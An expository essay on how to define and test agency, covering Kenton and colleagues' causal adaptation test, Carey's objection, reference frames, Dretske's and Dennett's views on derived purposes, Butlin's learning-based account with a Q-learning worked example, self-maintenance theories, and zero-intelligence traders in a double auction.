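Nobody has to tell the experimenter in advance which variable is a decision or what it is for. The procedure works like this:

1. List the variables and give each one a mechanism variable.
2. For every pair of variables, vary the first while holding all the others fixed. Draw an arrow if the second responds.
3. Take each arrow that runs from the mechanism of some variable W to the mechanism of another variable V, and make two checks. First, cut W off from everything it affects, and see whether V's mechanism still responds to changes in W's. Then cut V off from everything it affects, and see whether the response stops.
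4. If the answer to both checks is yes, label V a decision and W a goal of that decision. Decisions and goals that are linked in this way belong to the same agent.

For the mouse, step 2 involves trying different values of p and q.

| Chance of moving as chosen (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Going right finds it | Going left finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
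| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Moving the cheese reverses the best choice, and so does making the floor so slick that the mouse usually slips. With both changes, the mouse should go right again. Going right is better than going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is positive when p and q are both above or both below one half.

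In the last row, p falls from 0.75 to 0.60, so the mouse finds the cheese less often but should still go right. An experimenter who tried only this change would see no change in behavior and might wrongly conclude that the mouse is not an agent. The procedure therefore needs interventions that alter which action is best.

Step 3 separates what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. Suppose the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. Its choice no longer affects anything, so it has no reason to adjust to where the cheese is. Getting the cheese is therefore one of the mouse's goals in choosing. Now suppose that where the mouse ends up no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. It then has no reason to adjust to the ice, so reaching a particular square was only a means of getting the cheese.

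The score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* could not show whether a trader ultimately cares about her bank balance or about the retirement it pays for. An experimenter could find out by guaranteeing her the same retirement whatever her balance. If she then stops adjusting her trades to protect the balance, she wanted it for the sake of the retirement. The adaptation test also works for systems with very few possible actions. The mouse makes a single choice between two actions, which is too little for the behaviour test to assess, but it still passes the adaptation test.

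The same method can show whether a system aims at an effect or merely has it. Researchers had worried that programs that recommend content might push people towards extreme views, because extreme views make clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy was to reward the program for clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. An earlier analysis concluded that such a program would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on how the user model is made. If engineers fit it to past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations changes the model, and training with the changed model produces a different policy. The policy therefore adapts to how the program influences people, which is the sign of an aim under this definition.

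Kenton and colleagues prove, under five assumptions, that their procedure correctly identifies decisions, goals and agents. One assumption is that every agent makes the best possible choice after every intervention. Real mice have habits and real firms react slowly, so a system that doesn't respond to an intervention may still be an agent. Another assumption in effect rules out separate agents with a shared goal. If a robot helps a person and both want what the person wants, the procedure mistakes them for a single agent. The proof therefore applies to ideal agents, and an experiment on a real system would provide weaker evidence.

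### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose someone alters a heating system so that it cools the room instead. At 19°C the thermostat switches the unit on, the room gets colder, and the unit stays on permanently. The right rule for the altered unit would switch it on above 20.5°C and off below 19.5°C. The thermostat's rule does not change, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent.

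But if the designers had known that the unit would cool, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so the combination counts as an agent.

The paper's verdicts on reinforcement learning follow the same pattern. In reinforcement learning, a system adjusts its actions to raise the reward it collects over time. When training ends, engineers often freeze the learned decision rule, called a policy, so that it no longer changes. If its actions then start to have different effects, a frozen policy generally carries on as before, so it fails the test. The training process passes because training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy.

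In the first case a team of human designers does the adapting, while in the second a program that runs unattended can do it. Kenton and colleagues place no condition on what an agent is made of, so an automatic procedure for adjusting rules can be an agent by their definition. It is a separate question whether a goal that arises this way is the system's own.

The word "generally" also matters in the verdict on frozen policies. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, adopt the definition but treat agency as a matter of degree. They also require the system to represent how actions relate to outcomes. The thermostat still fails, because it has no such model and its thresholds are fixed. Among systems that do adapt, they distinguish three ways of doing it:

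- contextual, where a system changes its behaviour in the light of what has happened so far;
- parametric, where it changes the numbers that make up its rule, as a robotic hand does when it learns to compensate for a finger that has become less responsive;
- reflective, where it reconsiders its whole strategy, as people sometimes do.

They classify language models as contextual. Suppose a user tells a model at the start of a conversation that a certain command now deletes files instead of saving them. The model can avoid the command from then on, so it adapts to a change in what its actions do even though it is frozen, meaning that the numbers inside it stay the same. A learned policy that uses only the latest input cannot do this. The 2022 verdict therefore seems right for simple frozen policies but too sweeping for those that can use a long history.

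Whether a system appears to adapt also depends on how long an observer waits. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts. They borrow Dennett's classification, in which Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning and Gregorian agents by learning from others. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur, so a week-long experiment will detect only the person's adaptation.

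### The trading rule when fees rise

Suppose that the trading program, which buys after a rise and sells after a fall, runs in a deep market. The price moves by 1 at every step, and each move has a 60% chance of going in the same direction as the last. An order placed in the direction of the last move then gains, on average,

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.20

by the next step. Holding the position for longer adds a little, because the trend fades quickly, and the average gain never exceeds 0.25.

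The program makes money if the broker charges 0.05 per order. If the broker raises the fee to 0.30, orders lose money on average, however long the firm holds the position, and the best policy is to stop trading. The program keeps trading as before, because its rule uses only the direction of the last price change. A thousand orders will lose about 100 on average, measured at the step after each order.

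The fee has changed how orders affect profit, but the decision rule has not changed, so by the adaptation test the program is not an agent that pursues profit. The firm that owns it sees the losses on its broker's statement and rewrites the program or switches it off. The firm and the program together therefore pass the test, as do the thermostat and its designers together.

One could object that the comparison is unfair because the firm knew about the fee and the program had no information about it. A mouse that never found out about the cheese would also carry on as before. But the mouse can find out, and the experimenter must give it the chance. The program could run for a million steps while losses accumulated in an account it never reads. An experimenter could inform it of the fee only by rewriting it, and then the experimenter would have done the adapting. This reply works for a program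 this simple, but it shows that the test depends on judging whether a change informs a system or alters it.

The adaptation test handles this program better than the behaviour test, which led to opposite conclusions about the same code in two different markets. The adaptation test leads to the same conclusion in both, because the program would do nothing new if one market turned into the other.

### Ryan Carey's objection

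When Kenton and colleagues announced the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Ryan Carey commented that the definition works well on a diagram that already separates ordinary variables from mechanisms, but that physical systems don't come divided this way. Anyone applying the test to an animal or a machine first has to decide which part of it is the policy, and which of the things that shape the policy count as representing the effects of its actions. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and how accurate the ant's belief about the coming battle would have to be. He doubted that these questions have objectively right answers. In his view, the paper made the concept clearer, but mostly by showing how hard it is to identify agents.

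Tom Everitt, one of the paper's co-authors, agreed that the method relies on the division and pointed to an appendix that derives one from repeated trials. The appendix considers a program that repeatedly chooses between options and receives a reward each time. Its second choice depends on what it chose and received in the first round. Omitting the first round from the diagram leaves an arrow from how rewards work to how the program chooses. The division therefore treats whatever varies within a round as an ordinary variable and whatever carries over between rounds as part of a mechanism.

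This answers part of the objection, but someone still has to decide what counts as a round. Suppose the firm adds one line to its trading program: "stop for the rest of the day if the last 1,000 orders have lost money after fees." The program begins each day with an empty record. With a fee of 0.05 it will almost never stop early, and with a fee of 0.30 it will almost always stop after about 1,000 orders.

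Whether the program passes the test depends on what counts as a round. If each order is a round, it passes, because it trades when trading is profitable and changes its behaviour when the fee makes trading unprofitable. If each day is a round, it fails, because its rule for the day, including the line about losses, stays the same whatever the fee, and only the inputs change. Both descriptions are accurate, and nothing in the code favours either. The same ambiguity affects the language model that learns from a conversation. It can be described as changing its policy or as applying one fixed policy to a longer text.

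When asked about reflexes, Everitt said that a spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. The reflex reflects evolution's "decision", much as the thermostat reflects its designers' decision, and he said the same of the ant. He also wanted a theory of "proper agents", which are agents in themselves and do not merely inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. A human would qualify, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably would not. He described these thoughts as half-developed. They seem to be the most needed addition to the theory, because people who ask whether a thermostat is an agent are usually asking about the thermostat itself rather than its manufacturer.

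### Is including the designer a choice of frame?

Abel and colleagues argue that choices like these are unavoidable. They start from a widely used account of agency, in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They claim that an observer can apply each of these four conditions only after making a commitment that the system does not determine. Together, the four commitments make up a reference frame. The problem with the goal condition, that every behaviour fits some goal, came up earlier with the behaviour test. The other three conditions bear directly on the adaptation test.

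The boundary between an agent and the world is the most familiar case. A person feeling their way with a stick might reasonably count the stick as part of themselves or as part of the world. In a learning program built on a neural network, one can place the boundary around the whole network or around its last few layers, and quantities such as the best policy can depend on that choice.

Deciding whether a system is the source of its actions requires a list of causal variables, and the earlier paper by Kenton and colleagues supports Abel and colleagues on this point. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether their procedure finds an agent depends on which variables the modeller chooses, and they use a thermometer as an example. A designer draws a blueprint, the blueprint determines the thermometer, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. If the model includes all three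 variables, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are its goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes a decision aimed at correct readings. If the modeller leaves out only the readings, the thermometer becomes the goal.

Even the number of agents can depend on how detailed the model is. One common type of learning system has an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed model, Kenton and colleagues find two agents, because the critic adapts to make accurate predictions and the actor adapts to get high ratings from the critic. In a coarser model that leaves out the critic's variables, they find one agent, which pursues reward. They regard both models as correct.

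The last condition is adaptation. Abel and colleagues consider a policy that assigns an action to every input. One observer may say that it adapts because its output changes with its input, while another may say that it never adapts because it always gives the same output for the same input. The trading program with its extra line is such a policy, and so is the thermostat. On this view, the thermostat fails the adaptation test partly because Kenton and colleagues decided that only a change of rule counts as adaptation.

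Including the designer is a choice of frame in this sense. It widens the boundary to take in the people who made the device, so a redesign can count as adaptation. But removing the designers from the diagram does not remove their influence. In the model without a blueprint, the thermometer looked like a decision because its designers were still responding. To test the thermostat alone, the experimenter has to alter the heater after the thermostat has left the factory and keep anyone from replacing the thermostat. The frame therefore includes the timing of the intervention as well as the list of variables.

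Abel and colleagues go too far in calling such choices arbitrary, because the purpose of an inquiry settles which frame to use. Speed also depends on a frame. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both statements are objectively true. Similarly, it is a fact that the trading program alone will not respond to a higher fee, and that the program together with an attentive firm will. Someone who wants to know what happens if the fee rises overnight, while the staff are asleep, should leave the firm out, while someone forecasting the next three months should include it. The comparison with speed is imperfect because physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has such rules for agency.

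A wide frame lets almost any artefact pass the test, because it counts the maker as part of the system. A plumber who blocks a pipe with a rock would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together count as an agent, but we learn nothing about the rock from this. Kenton and colleagues defend the wide frame by arguing that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. That is a good reason to study the process, but it only weakly supports calling the product an agent.

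Checking whether a larger system still adapts after we remove a part helps to locate the agency within it. If the heater changed, the designers would still respond without the thermostat, but the thermostat would not respond without the designers. Likewise, the firm would still adapt without its original trading program, but the program would not adapt without the firm.

The program that tracks its own losses is harder to classify, because it does respond without the firm's intervention. Suppose the fee is back at 0.05, but the market changes so that each price move has only a 40% chance of continuing. Following the last move now loses an average of 0.20 by the next step, or 0.25 per order with the fee. The program detects the losses and stops for the day, which raises its average result from −0.25 to zero. A trader who understood the change would start selling after rises and buying after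 falls, and would make 0.15. The program therefore gains 0.25 of the 0.40 that adapting could have gained, but only after losing money on 1,000 orders every morning.

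## Can a thing built for someone's purpose have goals of its own?

The firm that set its trading program to stop for the day after 1,000 losing orders was protecting its own money. The program now responds to losses without help, but most people would still say that the goal of avoiding them belongs to the firm. On this view, the program has only what philosophers call a derived purpose. An original purpose is one a thing would have regardless of what anyone else wanted from it. Few people doubt that a thermostat's purpose is derived or that their own purposes are original. Philosophers disagree about whether an artefact could ever acquire original purposes, and some deny that anything has them.

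### Dretske's three conditions

The American philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished action from mere behaviour in his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and again in *Machines, plants and animals* (1999). Having thoughts and doing things does not by itself make something an agent, because its thoughts might have nothing to do with what it does. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, quotes Dretske's summary: "The thinking must explain the doing."

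Dretske meant something undemanding by "thinking". Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out his theory as three conditions. A type of output, B, is an action if:

1. the system has internal states of some type, R, that correlate with a feature of the environment, E;
2. the system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state;
3. it learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

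When a bird sees a red pellet, its visual system enters a certain state, R. While exploring, the bird happens to peck at some red pellets and finds them good to eat, and this reward strengthens the connection between R and pecking. If R had occurred at random, pecking in that state would have brought no more food than pecking at any other time, and the connection would not have formed. So the fact that R tracks red pellets helps explain why R now makes the bird peck. According to Dretske, R now represents red pellets, and a bird in that state believes, in a minimal sense, that there is one in front of it.

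Dretske's theory distinguishes what triggers a single peck from why that trigger leads to pecking rather than to flight or no response. R triggers the peck, and what happened to the bird earlier explains why R has that effect.

A thermostat, by contrast, fails the second condition because it learned nothing itself. It has an internal state that correlates with cold and switches on the boiler. This correlation helps explain why the thermostat is wired that way, but only because an engineer knew about it and used it.

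Dretske's other example is the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something inside the plant must track the season and trigger the change, but no gilia ever learned to change by trying several colours and keeping the one that worked. Botanists say the plant changes colour in order to attract pollinators. Dretske rejected "in order to" because the plants would change colour whether or not any pollinators came.

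This argument excludes the colour change but not plants in general. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are Plants Cognitive*, argue that experiments show learning and memory in plants, and that some plants may be genuine cognitive agents. If they are right, a plant could meet Dretske's conditions in some of what it does but not all, just as a person meets them in some activities but not in digesting food.

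### A coin detector goes to Panama

Dennett thinks no line separates the goals a thing was built to serve from goals of its own. In an argument he first circulated in 1986, he begins with the coin tester in an American vending machine. When a coin of the right weight, thickness, diameter and material drops in, the tester enters a state Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin as a quarter.

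Some slugs, which are worthless metal discs, put the device into state Q, and it rejects some good quarters. These are mistakes only because its makers and owners want it to detect quarters. A good enough slug affects the device exactly as a quarter does, so nothing in its workings makes it a quarter detector rather than a detector of quarters and slugs.

Suppose someone ships the device to Panama. American mints struck the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines cannot tell the two coins apart. A quarter-balboa puts the device into the same state as before, but in Panama this is the correct response, and a US quarter is now a kind of slug. The device's purpose has changed without any change to its internal workings.

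Dennett then considers the first coin the device accepts in Panama. If a drinks company chose the device because it can detect quarter-balboas, the first acceptance is already correct. If the device arrived by accident, the first acceptance means nothing, and later ones acquire a meaning once somebody notices the device is useful and puts it to work. Giving the device a memory would not determine which coins it was for, because a counter that had reached 1,435,792 in the United States would keep counting in Panama.

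Dennett's opponents, including the philosophers John Searle and Jerry Fodor, can accept all of this. They agree that an artefact's purpose depends on its users, and Fodor dismissed the example as irrelevant for that reason. They disagree with Dennett when he applies the same reasoning to people.

### A robot with a sleeping owner

Suppose a woman wants to see the year 2401 and can live that long only by hibernating in a capsule. The capsule will need energy and protection for over 400 years, and she cannot rely on distant descendants to look after it. She could install it in a fixed building with a good supply of water and sunlight, but the building could not move if someone decided to put a road through it. She therefore puts the capsule inside a large mobile robot.

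The robot has to find fuel, recognise danger and plan ahead. Other sleepers have robots too, so it must compete for supplies and decide when to form alliances. Its owner cannot advise it, so it has to work out its own subsidiary goals from its circumstances. Some of these may lead to projects that last a century, and some may harm her. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission.

Dennett uses the robot to argue as follows:

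1. If artefacts can have only derived purposes, all of the robot's purposes are derived, however sophisticated it becomes, because it exists only to protect its owner.
2. Human beings are also products of a design process. Natural selection built their bodies, and the biologist Richard Dawkins describes those bodies as "survival machines" for genes.
3. People can form aims that conflict with the spread of their genes, but the robot can likewise form aims that conflict with its owner's survival.
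4. If the robot's purposes are merely derived, then so are ours.

Dennett concludes that nobody has original purposes, though one could run the argument in reverse and conclude that the robot's purposes are as original as human ones. People still have goals in his view, because having a goal does not require an original purpose. Being built for someone else's benefit therefore does not prevent a thing from having goals.

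An obvious difficulty for Dennett's account is that genes want nothing. The robot gets its purpose from a woman who wants to live, but she gets hers from natural selection, which has no mind. Dennett replies that natural selection can favour a design for one reason rather than another without representing either reason. It favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because they beat rhythmically, and that is enough to make pumping blood their purpose.

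Many people who could accept derived goals will find the consequences of this reply much harder to accept. When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, its eye may have wrongly signalled a fly or correctly signalled a small dark moving thing. Dennett holds that if both interpretations fit the frog's evolutionary history equally well, no further fact decides between them. He accepts the same conclusion for human thoughts, and he denies that thinkers have special authority over what their own thoughts mean.

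An opponent can resist the argument by rejecting the analogy in the second step. Natural selection had no purposes to pass on, so human purposes are not derived from anybody's, whereas the robot's are. But suppose an identical robot arose by blind variation and selection among machines. The opponent would have to say that the evolved robot has original purposes and the designed one has none, although they behave alike in every situation. Ancestry seems a poor reason to distinguish them in this way. The robot argument therefore succeeds against the claim that having a maker rules out having goals. It does not show that the coin detector has goals, because the coin detector never forms a subsidiary goal or changes what it does.

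Dretske also objected more generally to Dennett's approach. In an essay that Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III* quotes at length, he compared explaining the mind to writing a recipe. Just as a recipe for candy cannot list candy as an ingredient, a recipe for thought cannot list somebody's interpretation, because interpreting already requires thought. This argument would refute the theory that observers create goals by attributing them. It is harder to use against Dennett, because he claims that behaviour contains real patterns whether or not anyone looks for them.

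### Why must a system learn?

Dretske did not think that having a maker disqualified the robot for ever. He told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original purposes but could not have them at the moment of its creation. The robot's states would start with only the functions that its engineers gave them. After it had spent some time learning from its surroundings, some of its states could have functions of their own. (He was not consistent about this. Butlin notes with surprise that in 1993 Dretske declared genuine artificial intelligence impossible, on the grounds that nothing artificial is a product of learning.)

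Dennett asks why the connection between a state and a behaviour has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest, removing its rivals for food. It has had no time to learn this, but the behaviour clearly has a purpose. Evolution, like learning, works by trial and error. Dennett argues that if trial and error within one lifetime can give an internal state a purpose, trial and error over many generations should be able to do the same.

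Fodor also questioned whether anything marks the end of learning. Suppose the bird pecks at a red bead. The peck is a mistake only if the bird has finished learning. Before then, it is one more trial, and its result will shape what R comes to stand for. Most animals never stop learning, so any boundary between the two periods looks arbitrary.

One reply to Dennett is that without a learning condition, thermostats and scarlet gilias would count as agents. Butlin calls this reply simple but unsatisfying, and it does assume that they are not agents, which Dennett disputes. He suggests that one could add an appeal to autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, which is independence from what the designers knew. The hungry bird's rule depends on what has happened to that bird, whereas the cuckoo's depends on what happened to its ancestors. If red pellets turned bitter, the bird would stop eating them,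 but a cuckoo chick would go on rolling out eggs even if it started getting less food as a result. Learning thus gives an individual the ability that the adaptation test is meant to detect.

A defender of Dretske can also say that natural selection and learning explain different things. Selection explains why there are gilias that change colour in summer, but not why a particular gilia does, because the plant inherited its genes and would have changed colour even if doing so had become useless in its own lifetime. The bird's learning does explain that particular bird's behaviour.

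Butlin grants the requirement to Dretske for the sake of argument and does not claim to have fully justified it. The replies seem to support a weaker claim than Dretske wanted. They give a reason to credit a goal to the individual rather than to its lineage or makers, but they do not show that unlearned behaviour has no goal at all.

### An image classifier that meets the conditions

Butlin himself objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to satisfy. His example is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, the network receives an image and assigns a probability to each category. It then receives the correct label, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the network to make the right answer more likely next time.

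After AlexNet has trained on enough images, some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas. The network learns to answer "panda" when that pattern occurs, because the pattern correlates with pandas. This meets all three of Dretske's conditions, so by his account AlexNet performs actions, yet it isn't trying to bring anything about. Having a function doesn't make it an agent, since a heart has a function too, without being an agent.

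Butlin traces the problem to how AlexNet learns. Its training is supervised, so the feedback on each answer specifies the correct answer, and its answers don't affect which image comes next. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the reward is a number that reflects how well things went without specifying the best action, and each action affects the situation in which the system has to act next. An action that earns nothing now may be the only way to reach a large reward later.

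He therefore proposes that something is an agent if and only if:

1. at least some of what it does varies with what it senses, and it came to respond in this way partly by learning;
2. the process that gave it these responses is sensitive to instrumental value, which means that information about how outputs change later inputs influences it, and that it works to increase some form of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

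"Instrumental" means useful as a means to something else. A robot that an engineer has programmed with the best route through a maze makes instrumental moves but has learned nothing, while AlexNet has learned but does nothing instrumental. Butlin also requires the two features to be connected, so that the learning responds to the later effects of what the system does.

### How a later reward changes an earlier choice

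Butlin illustrates this kind of learning with a method called Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each action it calculates the temporal-difference error,

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new state and a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The first two terms give a fresh estimate of what the action was worth, and the error is the difference between this and the old estimate. The program then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one.

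Suppose a program controls a simulated bird. The bird can peck at a crumb, which is worth 2 and ends the run, or pull a lever, which is worth nothing but opens a dish containing a pellet. Eating the pellet is worth 10 and ends the run. All the estimates start at zero, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target.

The first time the bird pulls the lever, the lever's estimate does not change. The reward is 0 and the program's estimate of future reward from the open dish is still 0, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. When the bird then eats the pellet, the error is 10 − 0 = 10, and the estimate for eating rises to 5.

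In the second run, pulling the lever still brings no reward, but it leads to a state whose estimate is now 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the lever's estimate rises to 2.25.

| Run with the lever | Error for the lever | New estimate for the lever | Error for eating | New estimate for eating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Second | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Third | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
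| After many runs | close to 0 | close to 9 | close to 0 | close to 10 |

The estimate for the crumb can never exceed 2, so after two runs with the lever the program rates the lever higher, even though pulling it has never itself earned a reward. With a longer chain of actions, each run would pass credit back one more step.

The program has to try the lever before it can learn the lever's value. If it pecked at the crumb once, the crumb's estimate would be 1 and the lever's would still be 0, so a program that always took the higher estimate would eat crumbs for ever. In practice, programmers make such systems choose at random some of the time. The discount factor, γ, must also be above zero. Otherwise the lever's estimate would stay at zero however often the program pulled it, and the program would learn only about immediate rewards.

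### Which systems Butlin's account includes

Butlin does not require this formula. A program can instead build a model of its surroundings and look several steps ahead, or average the total rewards that followed each action. The averaging method never represents which state an action leads to, but Butlin still counts it because the effects of actions shape what it learns.

On this account, a program that repeatedly chooses among slot machines and learns which pays best is generally not an agent, because its choices do not change the situation it faces next. The same is true of a language model trained only to predict the next word, since its predictions during training do not affect the text it receives afterwards. Reinforcement learning that scores whole replies seems to change this, because each word the model produces becomes part of its next input.

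The hardest case for Butlin is a mimic. Engineers could use supervised learning to train a second program on the simulated bird's recorded choices until it behaved identically. Butlin says that only the bird is an agent, since only the bird chooses as it does because of what its past choices led to. For the same reason, he says that a trained policy that no longer learns is still an agent, although it generally fails the adaptation test. He also accepts that a perfect replica of a person, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent until it had learned something.

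These verdicts are reasonable if "agent" describes why a system acts as it does. They are of little use for predicting what it will do next, because the mimic and the original will do the same thing. The account therefore explains well where a system's goals come from, but it should not replace tests of present behaviour.

### Who decides what counts as success?

A system with a goal must be able to fail. Butlin argues that learning can create standards of success and failure in much the way that natural selection does. A heart that does not pump has failed, because earlier hearts survived in the population by pumping. In a learning system, some dispositions survive because they brought reward, so we can judge later actions by whether they contribute to reward.

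Something can persist because of its effects without having a function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons everyone who tries to repair it, but nobody thinks the leak is for poisoning people. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in limiting functions of this kind to those that arise from processes such as natural selection and learning from feedback, which build complex systems that can reach the same result in varied conditions.

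A sceptic may still doubt that history can set a standard. Bauer describes this doubt before going on to defend natural purposes. Some lineages survive and others die out, but it is not obvious that the survivors have met a requirement or that the others have broken one. The simulated bird's estimates rise when reward arrives, but the sceptic can likewise say that only the programmer regards this as success.

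Butlin replies that every real form of learning itself has a function, because evolution or a designer produced it. This helps in the case of animals, but for programs it reintroduces a derived purpose, because the designer decided what the learning was for. In the example, the programmer made the pellet worth 10 but did not tell the bird to pull the lever. The bird's ultimate goal therefore came from the programmer, while its subsidiary goal of opening the dish came from its own experience.

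People did not choose to like sugar or dislike pain either. If an ultimate goal is your own only if you chose it, very few human goals qualify. It seems better to say that the simulated bird has a learned goal of its own, opening the dish, which serves a goal that someone gave it.

### Organisms that keep themselves going

Many philosophers of biology argue that an organism has goals that do not depend on any maker, because it has to keep acting in order to go on existing. In an influential version of this view, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) define an agent as an individual that is distinct from its surroundings, is a source of activity rather than merely undergoing what happens to it, and regulates its interactions with its surroundings according to a norm that comes from its own need to persist.

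Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* explains the reasoning behind such accounts. The parts of a living cell produce and maintain one another, forming a network that sustains itself. The cell constantly uses up energy and materials, so the network survives only if the cell takes in more. A bacterium swims towards food using its flagellum, a whip-like tail. Its goal is to maintain the whole network, and what the network needs in order to exist sets the standard that the swimming has to meet. A flame also sustains itself for a while, but it has no such network of parts, and nothing in it regulates its interactions with its surroundings.

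By this standard, something can be an agent without learning, whatever its history. The cuckoo chick is an agent, and so is the replica from the swamp as soon as it starts to breathe. A thermostat is not an agent, because its existence doesn't depend on whether it succeeds in keeping the house warm. It would still exist if the boiler failed and the house froze.

Fulda raises two objections to this account. One is that being necessary for survival is different from being the right means to a goal. If one route to the glucose were blocked, a bacterium would take another, so neither route is necessary for its survival. Yet taking each route is appropriate in its circumstances, and an account of goals should explain why.

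The other difficulty is that many goals have little to do with staying in existence. An animal that tries to catch an insect and misses has failed, but it usually survives. Its temperature control may work badly for years without killing it. An account that recognises only survival and non-existence has no way to describe doing something poorly. Reproduction makes the difficulty worse, because a Pacific salmon swims upstream to spawn, which seems as clear a goal as any, and then dies.

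Fulda compares this view with an ecological one, which defines a goal by a pattern of behaviour. On the second view, a goal is a state that a system tends to reach in many different conditions by choosing, from its available actions, those that suit the opportunities and obstacles it meets. This accounts for the insect and the salmon well, but it doesn't specify what a system must be made of, and it leaves borderline cases. Fulda proposes combining the two views, so that the pattern of behaviour defines agency and self-maintaining organisation explains how organisms achieve it. Another recent account, *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024), links agency to hierarchical structure and control, and builds on a general theory of goal-directed systems.

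A guided missile also reaches its target in many different conditions, but Fulda excludes missiles and thermostats from the class of agents because designers set their goals from outside. Dennett's robot challenges this claim. The self-maintenance view has a better answer to the robot, because it depends on how a thing works now rather than on who made it. The robot must find fuel to keep running, but it does not make its own parts. If it also ran a workshop that replaced every worn component, including the workshop's own, defenders of this view would have little reason to deny that it had goals of its own.

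### What a fixed rule would need

An ordinary thermostat would not become an agent on any of these views, even after another fifty years on the wall. Now suppose a manufacturer sells a thermostat that learns. It receives a reward for every minute the room is at 20°C while the owner is awake, and a penalty for using fuel. After some weeks it switches the boiler on at six each morning, because the owner gets up at seven and the room takes an hour to warm.

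Dretske's conditions require only that the device itself learned the link between an internal state and the switch, and that it learned this link because the state tracks something. This thermostat meets both. It learned to start the boiler when its internal clock reads six because that reading correlates with the owner getting up an hour later. A factory-set timer that starts the boiler at six does not meet the conditions, even if the two devices behave identically.

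Butlin would also require the thermostat to have learned its actions because of their later effects. Switching on at six uses fuel and brings no immediate reward, so the thermostat could learn to do it only if the reward for a warm room at seven were credited to the earlier action. It passes this test too, and would still pass if the manufacturer then stopped it from learning. By the same standard, the trading program that buys after a rise and sells after a fall would have to learn which orders to place from what those orders lead to. Whether real trading programs do this is an empirical question.

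For Dennett, a fixed rule can become an agent only as part of a system whose behaviour is varied enough to make talk of beliefs and desires useful. The learning thermostat has moved only a little way towards this. The rule needs no particular history, and it does not matter to him that the manufacturer chose the reward.

On the self-maintenance view, the thermostat would be no closer to being an agent even if it learned to predict the owner's habits perfectly, because a cold house would still do it no harm. To become an agent, it would have to be part of a system that maintains itself through its own activity, and the boiler would have to warm something the thermostat needed.

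## Does moving a market take an agent?

A rule can fail every test of agency and still have large effects. The trading program that buys after a rise and sells after a fall pushed the price from 100 to 104 in a thin market, although its rule contains nothing about where the price should go. Fixed rules have also produced price collapses and markets that settle at the level economic theory predicts, without aiming at either. People who see such outcomes often assume that someone was aiming at them.

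### Traders that choose prices at random

Much of the press blamed the stock-market crash of October 1987 on trading programs. The economist Shyam Sunder doubted this and designed a course on such programs at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (2022), he recalls that the students first traded with one another by keyboard and then wrote programs to trade for them.

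The market was a double auction, in which buyers can announce bids and sellers can announce asks at any time, and they trade when a bid meets an ask. There were six buyers and six sellers. Each seller had a cost for each unit, which they paid only if they sold it, and each buyer had a value. Nobody knew anyone else's costs or values. A seller whose first unit cost $34 gained $46 by selling it for $80. The equilibrium price, at which buyers want to buy as many units as sellers want to sell, was between $82 and $86.

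The students' prices quickly settled in the low eighties. Their programs started near $100, halfway along the permitted range of $0 to $200, and reached the equilibrium range soon afterwards, though with more volatility. The students then asked for a program from their teacher to compete against. Sunder and his colleague Dhananjay Gode wrote one whose strategy was a single line of code:

- a seller asks for a random price between its cost and $200;
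- a buyer bids a random price between zero and its value.

Every price within the range is equally likely. These "zero-intelligence" traders have no memory, do not learn and do not try to maximise profit. They are restricted only by what economists call a budget constraint, which stops them from proposing a price at which they would lose money.

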